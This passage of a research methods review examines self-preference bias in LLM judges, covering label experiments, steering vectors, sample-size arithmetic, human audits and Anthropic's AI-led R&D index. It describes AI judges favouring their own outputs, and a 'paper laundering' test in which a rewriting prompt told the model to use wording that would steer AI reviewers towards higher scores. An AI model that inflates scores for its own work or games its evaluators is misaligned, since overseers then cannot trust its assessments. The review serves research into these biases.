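The baseline corrects for inconsistency. LongCat was consistent on about 87% of the pairs that didn't include its own answers, and Claude on about 84%. If each model was as consistent on pairs that did include its own answers, LongCat chose its own in about 85% of its consistent verdicts on those pairs and Claude in about 23%.

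#### Whether the answers are really equal

GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point limit. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.66, which suggests that about a fifth of the variation in their combined score is error. At least a fifth of any gap between two models' average quality would then remain after matching. If LongCat's answers are typically a point better than a rival's, its answers in the "equal" pairs would still be about 0.2 points better.

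As a check, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Their groups matched the scores on whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of cases, which is respectable because the researchers deliberately chose close cases. However, this rate doesn't show whether the errors tend to favour one model. If the experts usually thought LongCat's answers were better than the answers they were matched with, quality would justify some of LongCat's preference.

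Changing the threshold made little difference. As it rose from 0 to 0.75 points, LongCat's self-preference fell from 33.6 to 26.6 points and Claude's stayed between −20 and −23. But if GPT-5 and Gemini both undervalue something that LongCat does well, a stricter threshold would not correct the error. Gemini also scored answers by two Gemma models, which Google also makes. If Gemini overrated those answers, they were worse than the answers they were matched with, and the Gemma judges' self-preference figures of 15 and 18 points would be too low.

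Other judges' verdicts on the same pairs would show whether LongCat's answers really are better, and the baselines should already contain many such verdicts.

The results by task type are harder to trust. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has an overall self-preference of 12 points, but between 34 and 54 points on each of the three main task types, which make up 86% of the requests. The remaining 14% couldn't bring the average down to 12.

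### The same output under different author labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* has models judge selections from a shared list instead of generated text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence. Because every sentence came from the shared list, no selection carried its model's writing style. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

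#### Without labels

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. The researchers therefore adjusted for each judge's leniency and for the quality of each model's selections.

After that adjustment, self-preference averaged 0.18 points across the ten judges. The average fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave most selections one of two adjacent scores. Excluding them is reasonable, because judges that barely distinguish good work from bad can look more partial than they are, as Qwen 2.5 7B did on MT-bench.

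Individual judges may still have been biased, even though the average self-preference was near zero. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let self-preference differ between them, its standard deviation was 0.41 points, so some judges may have favoured their own selections by half a point while others marked theirs down.

#### With labels

For each judge, the researchers made 40 pairs. Each pair matched one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored about equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", regardless of which was true. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, and the effect was about the same whether the labels were true or false.

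This design holds quality fixed better than the other three because the judge scores the same selection under both labels. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, but that is not further evidence against unlabelled self-preference. If a judge had been giving its own selections an extra half point, the matching would have paired them with selections that were half a point better, and the comparison would not have shown the extra half point.

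Compared with the unlabelled scores, the label "your own" raised scores by an average of 0.15 points across the ten judges, and "another language model" lowered them by 0.28. About two-thirds of the gap between the two labels was therefore a penalty for other models. The effects varied by judge: Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of selections labelled as its own by 0.28 points and barely changed the others, while GPT-5.5 left its "own" scores unchanged and lowered the others by 0.34.

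The label may also have conveyed more than authorship. The prompt also described the selection as "made earlier as most useful" for writing a story. A judge might give a high score to agree with its supposed earlier choice, without favouring itself as an author. Telling the judge that it had already approved another model's selection would test this.

The researchers repeated the experiment with written research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, about 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story selections. It raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility, so judges don't simply give everything labelled as theirs a higher mark. In an earlier test in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's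 preferences on one set of news summaries but had no clear effect on another.

#### When nobody states the author

Most evaluations don't tell the judge who wrote an output, so a label effect can occur only to the extent that the judge can identify the author. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Suppose a judge with that accuracy adds 0.43 points to any output it identifies as its own, as it would if the output were labelled. It would add them to 73.5% of its own outputs and 26.5% of the others, giving its own outputs an average advantage of (0.735 − 0.265) × 0.43 = 0.20 points, less than half the label effect. If it could not identify its own work, there would be no advantage.

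The label results apply more directly when the prompt reveals the author. For example, a user may ask a model to assess its previous answer, or an AI agent may check its own earlier work in the same conversation.

### Why medical answers gave a different result

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found clear self-preference when models ranked medical answers shown without names, whereas the story selections showed none on average. The most obvious difference is that the medical judges read prose the models had written, so they could respond to familiar phrasing or recognise their own. Neither was possible with the story selections, which used sentences from a shared list.

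The medical judges may also have agreed with the substance of their own answers, since a model that recommends a treatment when answering will often prefer it when judging. Choices of story elements were much less stable. Two selections by Claude Opus 4.7 typically shared about seven of their 20 elements, and two by Mistral Large 3 shared fewer than three. A judge looking at its own earlier selection might well have chosen differently the second time.

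The studies also used different measures. A small bonus can move a piece of work several places in a ranking, while a seven-point rating shows only the bonus. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the interval for the eight remaining story judges excludes a bonus as large as the 0.17 points found on the medical panel's five-point scale.

Revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference in the medical study, but the label "your own selection" strongly affected the story scores. A model may not know the name its developer sells it under, and names carry reputations. Testing both kinds of label on the same outputs would show whether the wording matters.

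### Rewriting the same content

A researcher can also keep the content and change the style. *LLM-REVal* and the hiring study both had LLMs reword human text, but neither could rule out that the new wording was clearer. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* tests a practice it calls paper laundering. The researchers had GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, using an AI review of the paper. This cost about $0.25 per paper. AI reviewers scored the new versions an average of 0.45 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, across four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models.

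The rewrites did not hold content fixed. The rewriter received the original score and the reviewer's criticisms, with instructions to address every weakness, deepen the analysis and aim for a 10. One prompt also included an instruction to use wording that would steer an AI reviewer towards a better score. The 0.45-point increase therefore combines the effects of style, replies to specific criticisms and deliberate persuasion. It is good evidence that authors can raise AI scores with little effort, but it doesn't measure how much reviewers prefer AI prose.

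The rewriting models ran no new experiments, so the underlying research was no better, but the papers could still have improved as texts. The researchers argue that they did not, citing the new versions' greater use of hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and words of emphasis, such as "robust". But a hedge is an improvement if it corrects an overclaim. The more substantial edits were mostly invented interpretations that the results did not support, which would make a paper worse. Experts could separate these effects by comparing the two versions without knowing which was which. If they saw no improvement where the AI reviewers added half a point, the increase would be hard to justify.

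GPT reviewers' scores tended to rise more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which the researchers call consistent with self-preference. But only GPT models rewrote the papers, so the difference could also arise because GPT reviewers respond more strongly to any revision. If Claude had rewritten the papers too, the subtraction used for models A and B would have given the two families' combined favouritism.

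In ordinary use, few outputs have been revised to address the judge's criticisms, so the gain from simply polishing a text with AI is probably smaller than in the experiment. The experiment is closer to self-revising systems such as *CriticGen*.

### Training a judge to recognise its own text

Panickssery and colleagues kept the outputs the same and changed the judge. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own news summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

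Causation could have run in the opposite direction if training had improved the summaries and their quality had made them easier to identify. But judges did not generally prefer the trained models' new summaries to the originals. The researchers also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, which the researchers take as evidence that the relationship was not an artefact of recognition training.

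The unrelated tasks also allow another explanation. Before training, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its preferences when the two summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%. A judge that always chooses the first summary scores 50% for both recognition and self-preference. Training that makes its choices depend more on the summaries themselves rather than their order could move both scores away from 50% together, even if recognition doesn't cause the preference. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence for a causal link. All the models in this 2024 study are now several generations old.

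One result suggests that asking a model whether it wrote a text is a poor test of self-recognition. When GPT-4 was given summaries one at a time, it almost never labelled them as its own, even when they were. Its ratings still showed signs of self-preference.

### Steering a judge's internal activations

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce self-preference by changing a judge's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models supplied gold labels by majority vote. The researchers averaged the activations from biased choices and, separately, those from unbiased ones. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector, which they added to the judge's activations in later comparisons. They also found vectors by adjusting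 the numbers in them step by step until the judge made the desired choices.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. An ideal correction would change all the verdicts in the first column of results and none in the other two.

| Change to the judge | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
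| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on labelled examples | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The 97% is less impressive alongside the other columns, because the averaged vectors reversed almost as many correct choices of the judge's own summary as incorrect ones. An instruction to choose the other summary would do much the same. In a test with 100 cases of each of the three kinds, the unchanged judge would be right in 200 of the 300. With authors hidden, it would be right in 187 with the averaged vector, 200 with the optimised vector and 230 after fine-tuning.

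Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions in the activations, or a pattern that adding one vector cannot capture. Their experiment shows that the vectors change the verdicts, but not that they act on anything specific to authorship. Researchers could test this by applying the same vectors to pairs of summaries by two other models. If many of those verdicts also reversed, the vectors would be altering the judge's choices in general.

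Changing the instructions is a simpler intervention. Yang and colleagues asked four judges that showed self-preference to choose between the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%, and by 69.9% for LongCat. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably reduce it.

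### Separating recognition from familiarity

Each of the three possible causes predicts a different pattern of results:

| Test | Recognising own text | Liking familiar text | Reacting to a stated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the authors' names | Preference remains | Preference remains | Preference disappears |
| Swap the labels on the same texts | Depends on whether the judge believes the label | No change | Preference reverses |
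| Compare own text with an equally predictable text by someone else | Preference remains | Preference disappears | No preference without labels |
| Reword own text so that it is equally predictable but no longer recognisable | Preference disappears | Preference remains | No preference without labels |

A judge could react to the stated author, favour text it recognises as its own, and favour text that is familiar to it, all at once. The evidence for the first effect is the most direct, because those experiments change only the author label. Recognition and familiarity are harder to separate, since a model's own text is usually both recognisable and predictable to it.

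*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* argues against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. Without labels, judges showed no self-preference on average, even though each judge's own choice of story elements should have been familiar to it. But *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* concerns how predictable the wording is, and all the wording in the story experiment came from the same list, so the result is weak evidence of how judges treat prose.

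The medical judges ranked answers from their sibling models almost as favourably as their own. That fits a preference for familiar text, because siblings probably write alike, but a judge could also mistake a sibling's answer for its own. In Pombal and colleagues' programming results, judges were lenient towards their own programs only when they identified them as theirs, which suggests but does not prove that recognition explains the favouritism.

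Panickssery and colleagues suggested rewording a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the model still prefers it. But rewording usually makes the text less predictable to the judge as well. A researcher would need to measure perplexity before and after, and keep only the versions where it hardly changed. Blind raters would also have to confirm that the new wording was as good as the old.

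## Sizing the study and reporting what stays uncertain

The right design depends on the question and on which outputs and judges a researcher can get:

| Question | Obtainable data | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Does a judge favour its own model? | Models from at least three unrelated families, all able to write and judge | Crossed design |
| Does a judge favour its own model? | Two judges, plus outputs by an unrelated model | Difference-in-differences |
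| Does a judge favour its own wrong answers? | Tasks with answer keys or tests | Gold labels with the Evaluator Quality Baseline |
| Do AI judges prefer AI writing? | Matched human and AI texts, plus human judges who do not know the authors | Four-cell comparison |
| Do judges react to a stated author? | Control over the prompt | Randomly assigned author labels |
| Did past reviewers favour AI-assisted work? | Archived scores | Comparison of reviews of the same output |
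| Whose work is better? | Judge scores for everything, human scores for a random sample | Human audit |
| Whose work is better? | One judge's closed-loop scores and nothing else | Bounds |

### Why favouritism needs a large sample

Several of these designs estimate favouritism as an interaction, a difference between two differences, which is harder to measure than a simple difference. Suppose a study collects N scores, split equally among the four cells of the table with AI and human writers and judges. Scores within each cell have a standard deviation of σ. A main effect, such as the AI judge's greater leniency, compares one half of the scores with the other. Each half has N/2 scores, so its mean has a variance of 2σ²/N, and

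standard error of the main effect = √(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N

The difference-in-differences uses four separate means, each based on only N/4 scores and with a variance of 4σ²/N:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction takes four times as many scores as detecting a main effect of the same size. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study needs about 780 scores for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point main effect at the 5% level, and about 3,140 for a 0.3-point interaction.

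Interactions are also often smaller than main effects. In the peer-review records, AI-assisted reviews were 0.244 points more lenient towards human-written papers, and this leniency was only 0.096 points greater for AI-assisted papers. In a balanced four-cell study, detecting an interaction of 0.096 points would take about 26 times as many scores as detecting a main effect of 0.244.

Unequal cell sizes reduce precision further, because the smallest cell limits it. If one cell has 100 scores with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the interaction is at least 0.15, however many scores the other three cells contain. The study could then reliably detect only interactions of about 0.42 points or more.

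Having both judges score the same outputs reduces the number of scores needed, because differences in quality between outputs cancel when the judges' scores are compared. If the judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5, about the average among the Agents4Science reviewers, detecting the 0.3-point interaction takes about 1,570 scores instead of 3,140. The number needed for the main effect falls by the same proportion, so the interaction still needs four times as many.

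### Repeated scores of the same output

Asking a judge to score the same essay ten times does not give the researcher ten essays. The repeats average out the judge's inconsistency between runs, but they all share whatever is unusual about that essay. If m outputs each receive k scores, and two scores of the same output have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose a study has 100 outputs, each scored ten times, with a correlation of 0.8 between scores of the same output. The 1,000 scores then give only as much information as about 122 independent ones, and unlimited repeats would raise that only to 125. Treating all 1,000 as independent would give a standard error of 0.05, when the correct figure is about 0.14.

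Answers to the same prompt can also resemble each other, as can scores from the same human rater. One way to account for this is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. The researcher should resample whole prompts, with all their answers and scores, instead of individual scores.

The precision of a claim about LLM judges in general also depends on the number of judge models. In the story-selection experiment, self-preference had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across the ten judges. Even if each judge had scored unlimited selections, the estimated average for similar judges would still have a standard error of 0.41/√10 = 0.13 points. Models from the same family add less information than this formula assumes.

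### Bounds for data that cannot grow

Suppose model A gave its own outputs an average of 7.2 and model B's an average of 6.6, and nobody can collect any more scores. The scores alone cannot divide the 0.6-point gap between quality and favouritism, but a limit on the favouritism also limits the quality gap. If the observed gap is G and A's favouritism lies between 0 and F, then

G − F ≤ q(A) − q(B) ≤ G

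If F is 0.4, A's work is between 0.2 and 0.6 points better than B's. If F is 1, the range is −0.4 to 0.6, so either model could be the better writer. This approach is called partial identification. Frauen and colleagues recommend it for quantifying possible bias, along with sensitivity analysis, which examines how a conclusion changes when an assumption does.

A simple sensitivity analysis calculates how much favouritism would overturn the ranking. Here, anything above 0.6 points would, and a researcher can report that threshold without choosing a value for F. When k judges contribute equally to an average, each model's score for itself has a weight of 1/k, so the threshold is kG.

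The lower limit of zero is also an assumption. In the experiment with equal-quality answers, nine of the 20 judges significantly preferred other models' answers to their own. If A might mark its own work down by as much as F, the upper bound becomes G + F.

The formula also works only if the same judge scored both groups. If A scored only its own work and B only its own, the score gap includes their difference in leniency. If that difference could be up to 1 point in either direction, and each model's favouritism could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, the quality gap could be anywhere from −0.8 to 2.0. A 1-point allowance is modest, since two of the Agents4Science reviewers differed by 1.9 points on a six-point scale.

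Sampling error widens the bounds. With a standard error of 0.1 for the observed gap, the range of 0.2 to 0.6 becomes roughly 0 to 0.8. More scores of the same kind would shrink the range towards 0.2 to 0.6, but could not make it narrower than that.

A researcher should not take F from another task or model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimated favouritism was at least five times as large on MindEval as on MT-bench, and GPT's was about five times Claude's on MT-bench. It is better to estimate F in a pilot study with the same judge, task, instructions and scale, and to use the upper end of the pilot's confidence interval. Without a pilot, it is safer to report only the threshold.

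### A small human audit

If people can score some of the outputs, the researcher can correct the judge's averages. The estimator for each group is

corrected mean = judge's mean for all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) in the audited sample

Suppose experts score 200 randomly chosen outputs from each group in the example above:

| | A's outputs | B's outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
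| Judge's mean | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| Average human-minus-judge difference | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Corrected mean | 6.7 | 6.5 | 0.2 |

If the human-minus-judge differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 across 200 outputs in each group, the corrected gap has a standard error of √(1.5²/200 + 1.5²/200) = 0.15. This ignores sampling error in the judge's means, which is small if the judge scored many outputs. If the judge scored 5,000 outputs per group and its scores also had a standard deviation of 1.5, including that error would raise the standard error only to about 0.153.

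The 95% interval for the corrected gap runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the audit does not show which model is better, although the judge did exaggerate A's lead by the experts' standard. Detecting a true gap of 0.2 with 80% probability would require about 880 audited outputs per group. The audit also does not show why the judge's scores needed a correction of 0.4 points. The cause could be favouritism or a general preference for qualities that A's writing happens to have.

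The judge's scores are worth using only if they predict the human scores reasonably well. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, experts working without the judge would have to score about 356 outputs per group to match this audit's precision. But if the differences between human and judge scores varied more than the human scores did, using the judge's scores would make the estimate less precise.

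The audited outputs must be a random sample of each group, unlike the papers that experts reviewed at Agents4Science. The same experts should score both groups, without seeing the authors' names or the judge's scores. Their scores will still reflect any preference they have for one group's style.

### When the judge's errors differ between groups

Many evaluations use pass-or-fail verdicts instead of scores. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a share p of the outputs is good, the judge will pass

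sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows how a small difference in a judge's sensitivity between two groups can make a real improvement look like a decline. Suppose a company revises an AI system, and the share of good outputs rises from 63% to 65%. The judge has a specificity of 95% for both versions, but its sensitivity is 90% for the old version and 87% for the new one.

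| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 points |
| Passed, with equal sensitivity (90%) | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.70 points |
| Passed, with lower sensitivity to the new version (87%) | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

A judge that makes the same errors on both versions shrinks the measured improvement but keeps its direction. The three-point loss of sensitivity, however, makes the better version look slightly worse, and in this example a loss of about 2.6 points would hide the improvement. With 500,000 independent tasks per version, the 95% interval for the measured difference would run from about −0.44 to −0.06 points, so the researcher would confidently conclude that the better version is worse.

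Schultzberg names self-preference as one possible cause of such differences. Suppose GPT-5's programs truly pass 90% of tests and a rival's pass 92%, and that GPT-5 judges both with a sensitivity of 95%. With GPT-5's false-pass rates from the rubric study (38% for its own programs and 1.9% for unrelated models'), the measured pass rates would be about 89.3% for GPT-5 and 87.6% for the rival, wrongly putting GPT-5 ahead.

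Human labels for outputs from both groups can reveal the problem, but detecting small differences takes many labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 87%, a study needs about 1,770 good outputs per group, which means labelling roughly 2,800 outputs per group in total. An audit of 200 per group is useful for finding large gaps but is too small to confirm a two-point improvement.

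A company should also keep running its audits after it starts relying on the judge. If it releases every change that the judge scores highly and runs user trials only on the rest, it will stop learning whether high scores lead to good results. Schultzberg recommends also running trials on a random fraction of the high-scoring changes before release.

Precise ratings may still measure the wrong thing. Schultzberg had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly headlines told readers what an article contained, then compared the ratings with clicks in 183 randomised headline tests. After correction for noise, differences in the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. The ratings may still have been accurate, because clarity and clicks are different goals.

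### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measurements that would help the public track AI development. The company's R&D Automation Index rates tasks on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, called "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement.

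Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's models rated the tasks, so the judge and the worker came from the same model family.

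#### What outsiders have checked

When Anthropic published the index, it was still planning outside checks. The company said it would embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal data, to monitor metrics such as these. It also acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, as Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

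An outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, followed in November. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to judge how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, and argued that publishing the details could help other developers speed up.

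METR's finding makes a growing role for Claude more plausible, but it does not confirm the 26% figure, because research could double in speed whether Claude led 10% or 40% of the tasks.

#### What a reader can infer

The low February figure limits how much a fixed error rate could have inflated the results. If the rating models had wrongly labelled 5% of all other work as led by Claude, the February figure would have been at least about 5%. A fixed error rate can therefore explain only about one of the 26 points, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

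The error rate could have risen, however, because the mix of work changed. A task at level 3 is much easier to mistake for level 4 than a task that a person did alone. Suppose 90% of the August work was at level 3 or above, and the raters recognised every true level-4 task but also put one in five level-3 tasks at level 4. If x is the true level-4 share, then

x + 0.2 × (0.90 − x) = 0.26

which gives x = 0.10. The true share would be 10% instead of 26%. The same error rate would fit the February figure only if less than 5% of the work was at level 3 then, so the February breakdown by level is important evidence. The raters could also have erred in the other direction. If they missed a fifth of the level-4 tasks and made no other mistakes, the true share would be 32.5%.

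Hiding the author's identity cannot help here, because the rater has to decide who did the work. Having a model from another developer rate the same records would test for favouritism towards Claude. A human audit would also catch errors common to all AI raters. If people checked 400 randomly chosen August tasks and disagreed with the models on 10% of them about whether Claude led, the corrected share of Claude-led tasks would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A separate sample from February would show whether the error rate had changed.

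The human reviews in Anthropic's monitoring system would not replace such an audit. Mint reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of the highest-priority cases. Those cases can show whether the flags were justified, but not how many problems the system missed.

Measures that don't depend on an AI rater could provide further evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. That share could also rise because computing costs went up, so a rise would support the index without validating any particular percentage. Neither these measures nor the index shows how good the AI-led work was.

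### What a report must disclose

A report in which AI models judge AI-written work should state:

- the exact version and model family of every generator and judge, and any AI assistance in texts labelled as human
- the instructions, criteria and scale, and whether judges saw authors' names, reference answers or each other's scores
- how the researchers chose the outputs, and which ones they excluded
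- the number of outputs, the mean score and the standard deviation for every combination of generator and judge, with each model's scores for itself shown separately
- the number of separate prompts, outputs and repeated scores, and how the standard errors account for repeats
- the assumption that separates quality from favouritism, such as equal response to quality by all judges
- the amount of favouritism that would overturn the main ranking, and the source of any limit placed on it
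- who supplied the gold labels, what they knew about the authors and how often they agreed
- the judge's error rates for each group, with confidence intervals
- the size of any human audit, how the researchers sampled it, and the results before and after correction
- every comparison the researchers tested, and which ones they had planned in advance
- any stake the researchers or their employer have in the models, and any evidence they withheld from outside reviewers
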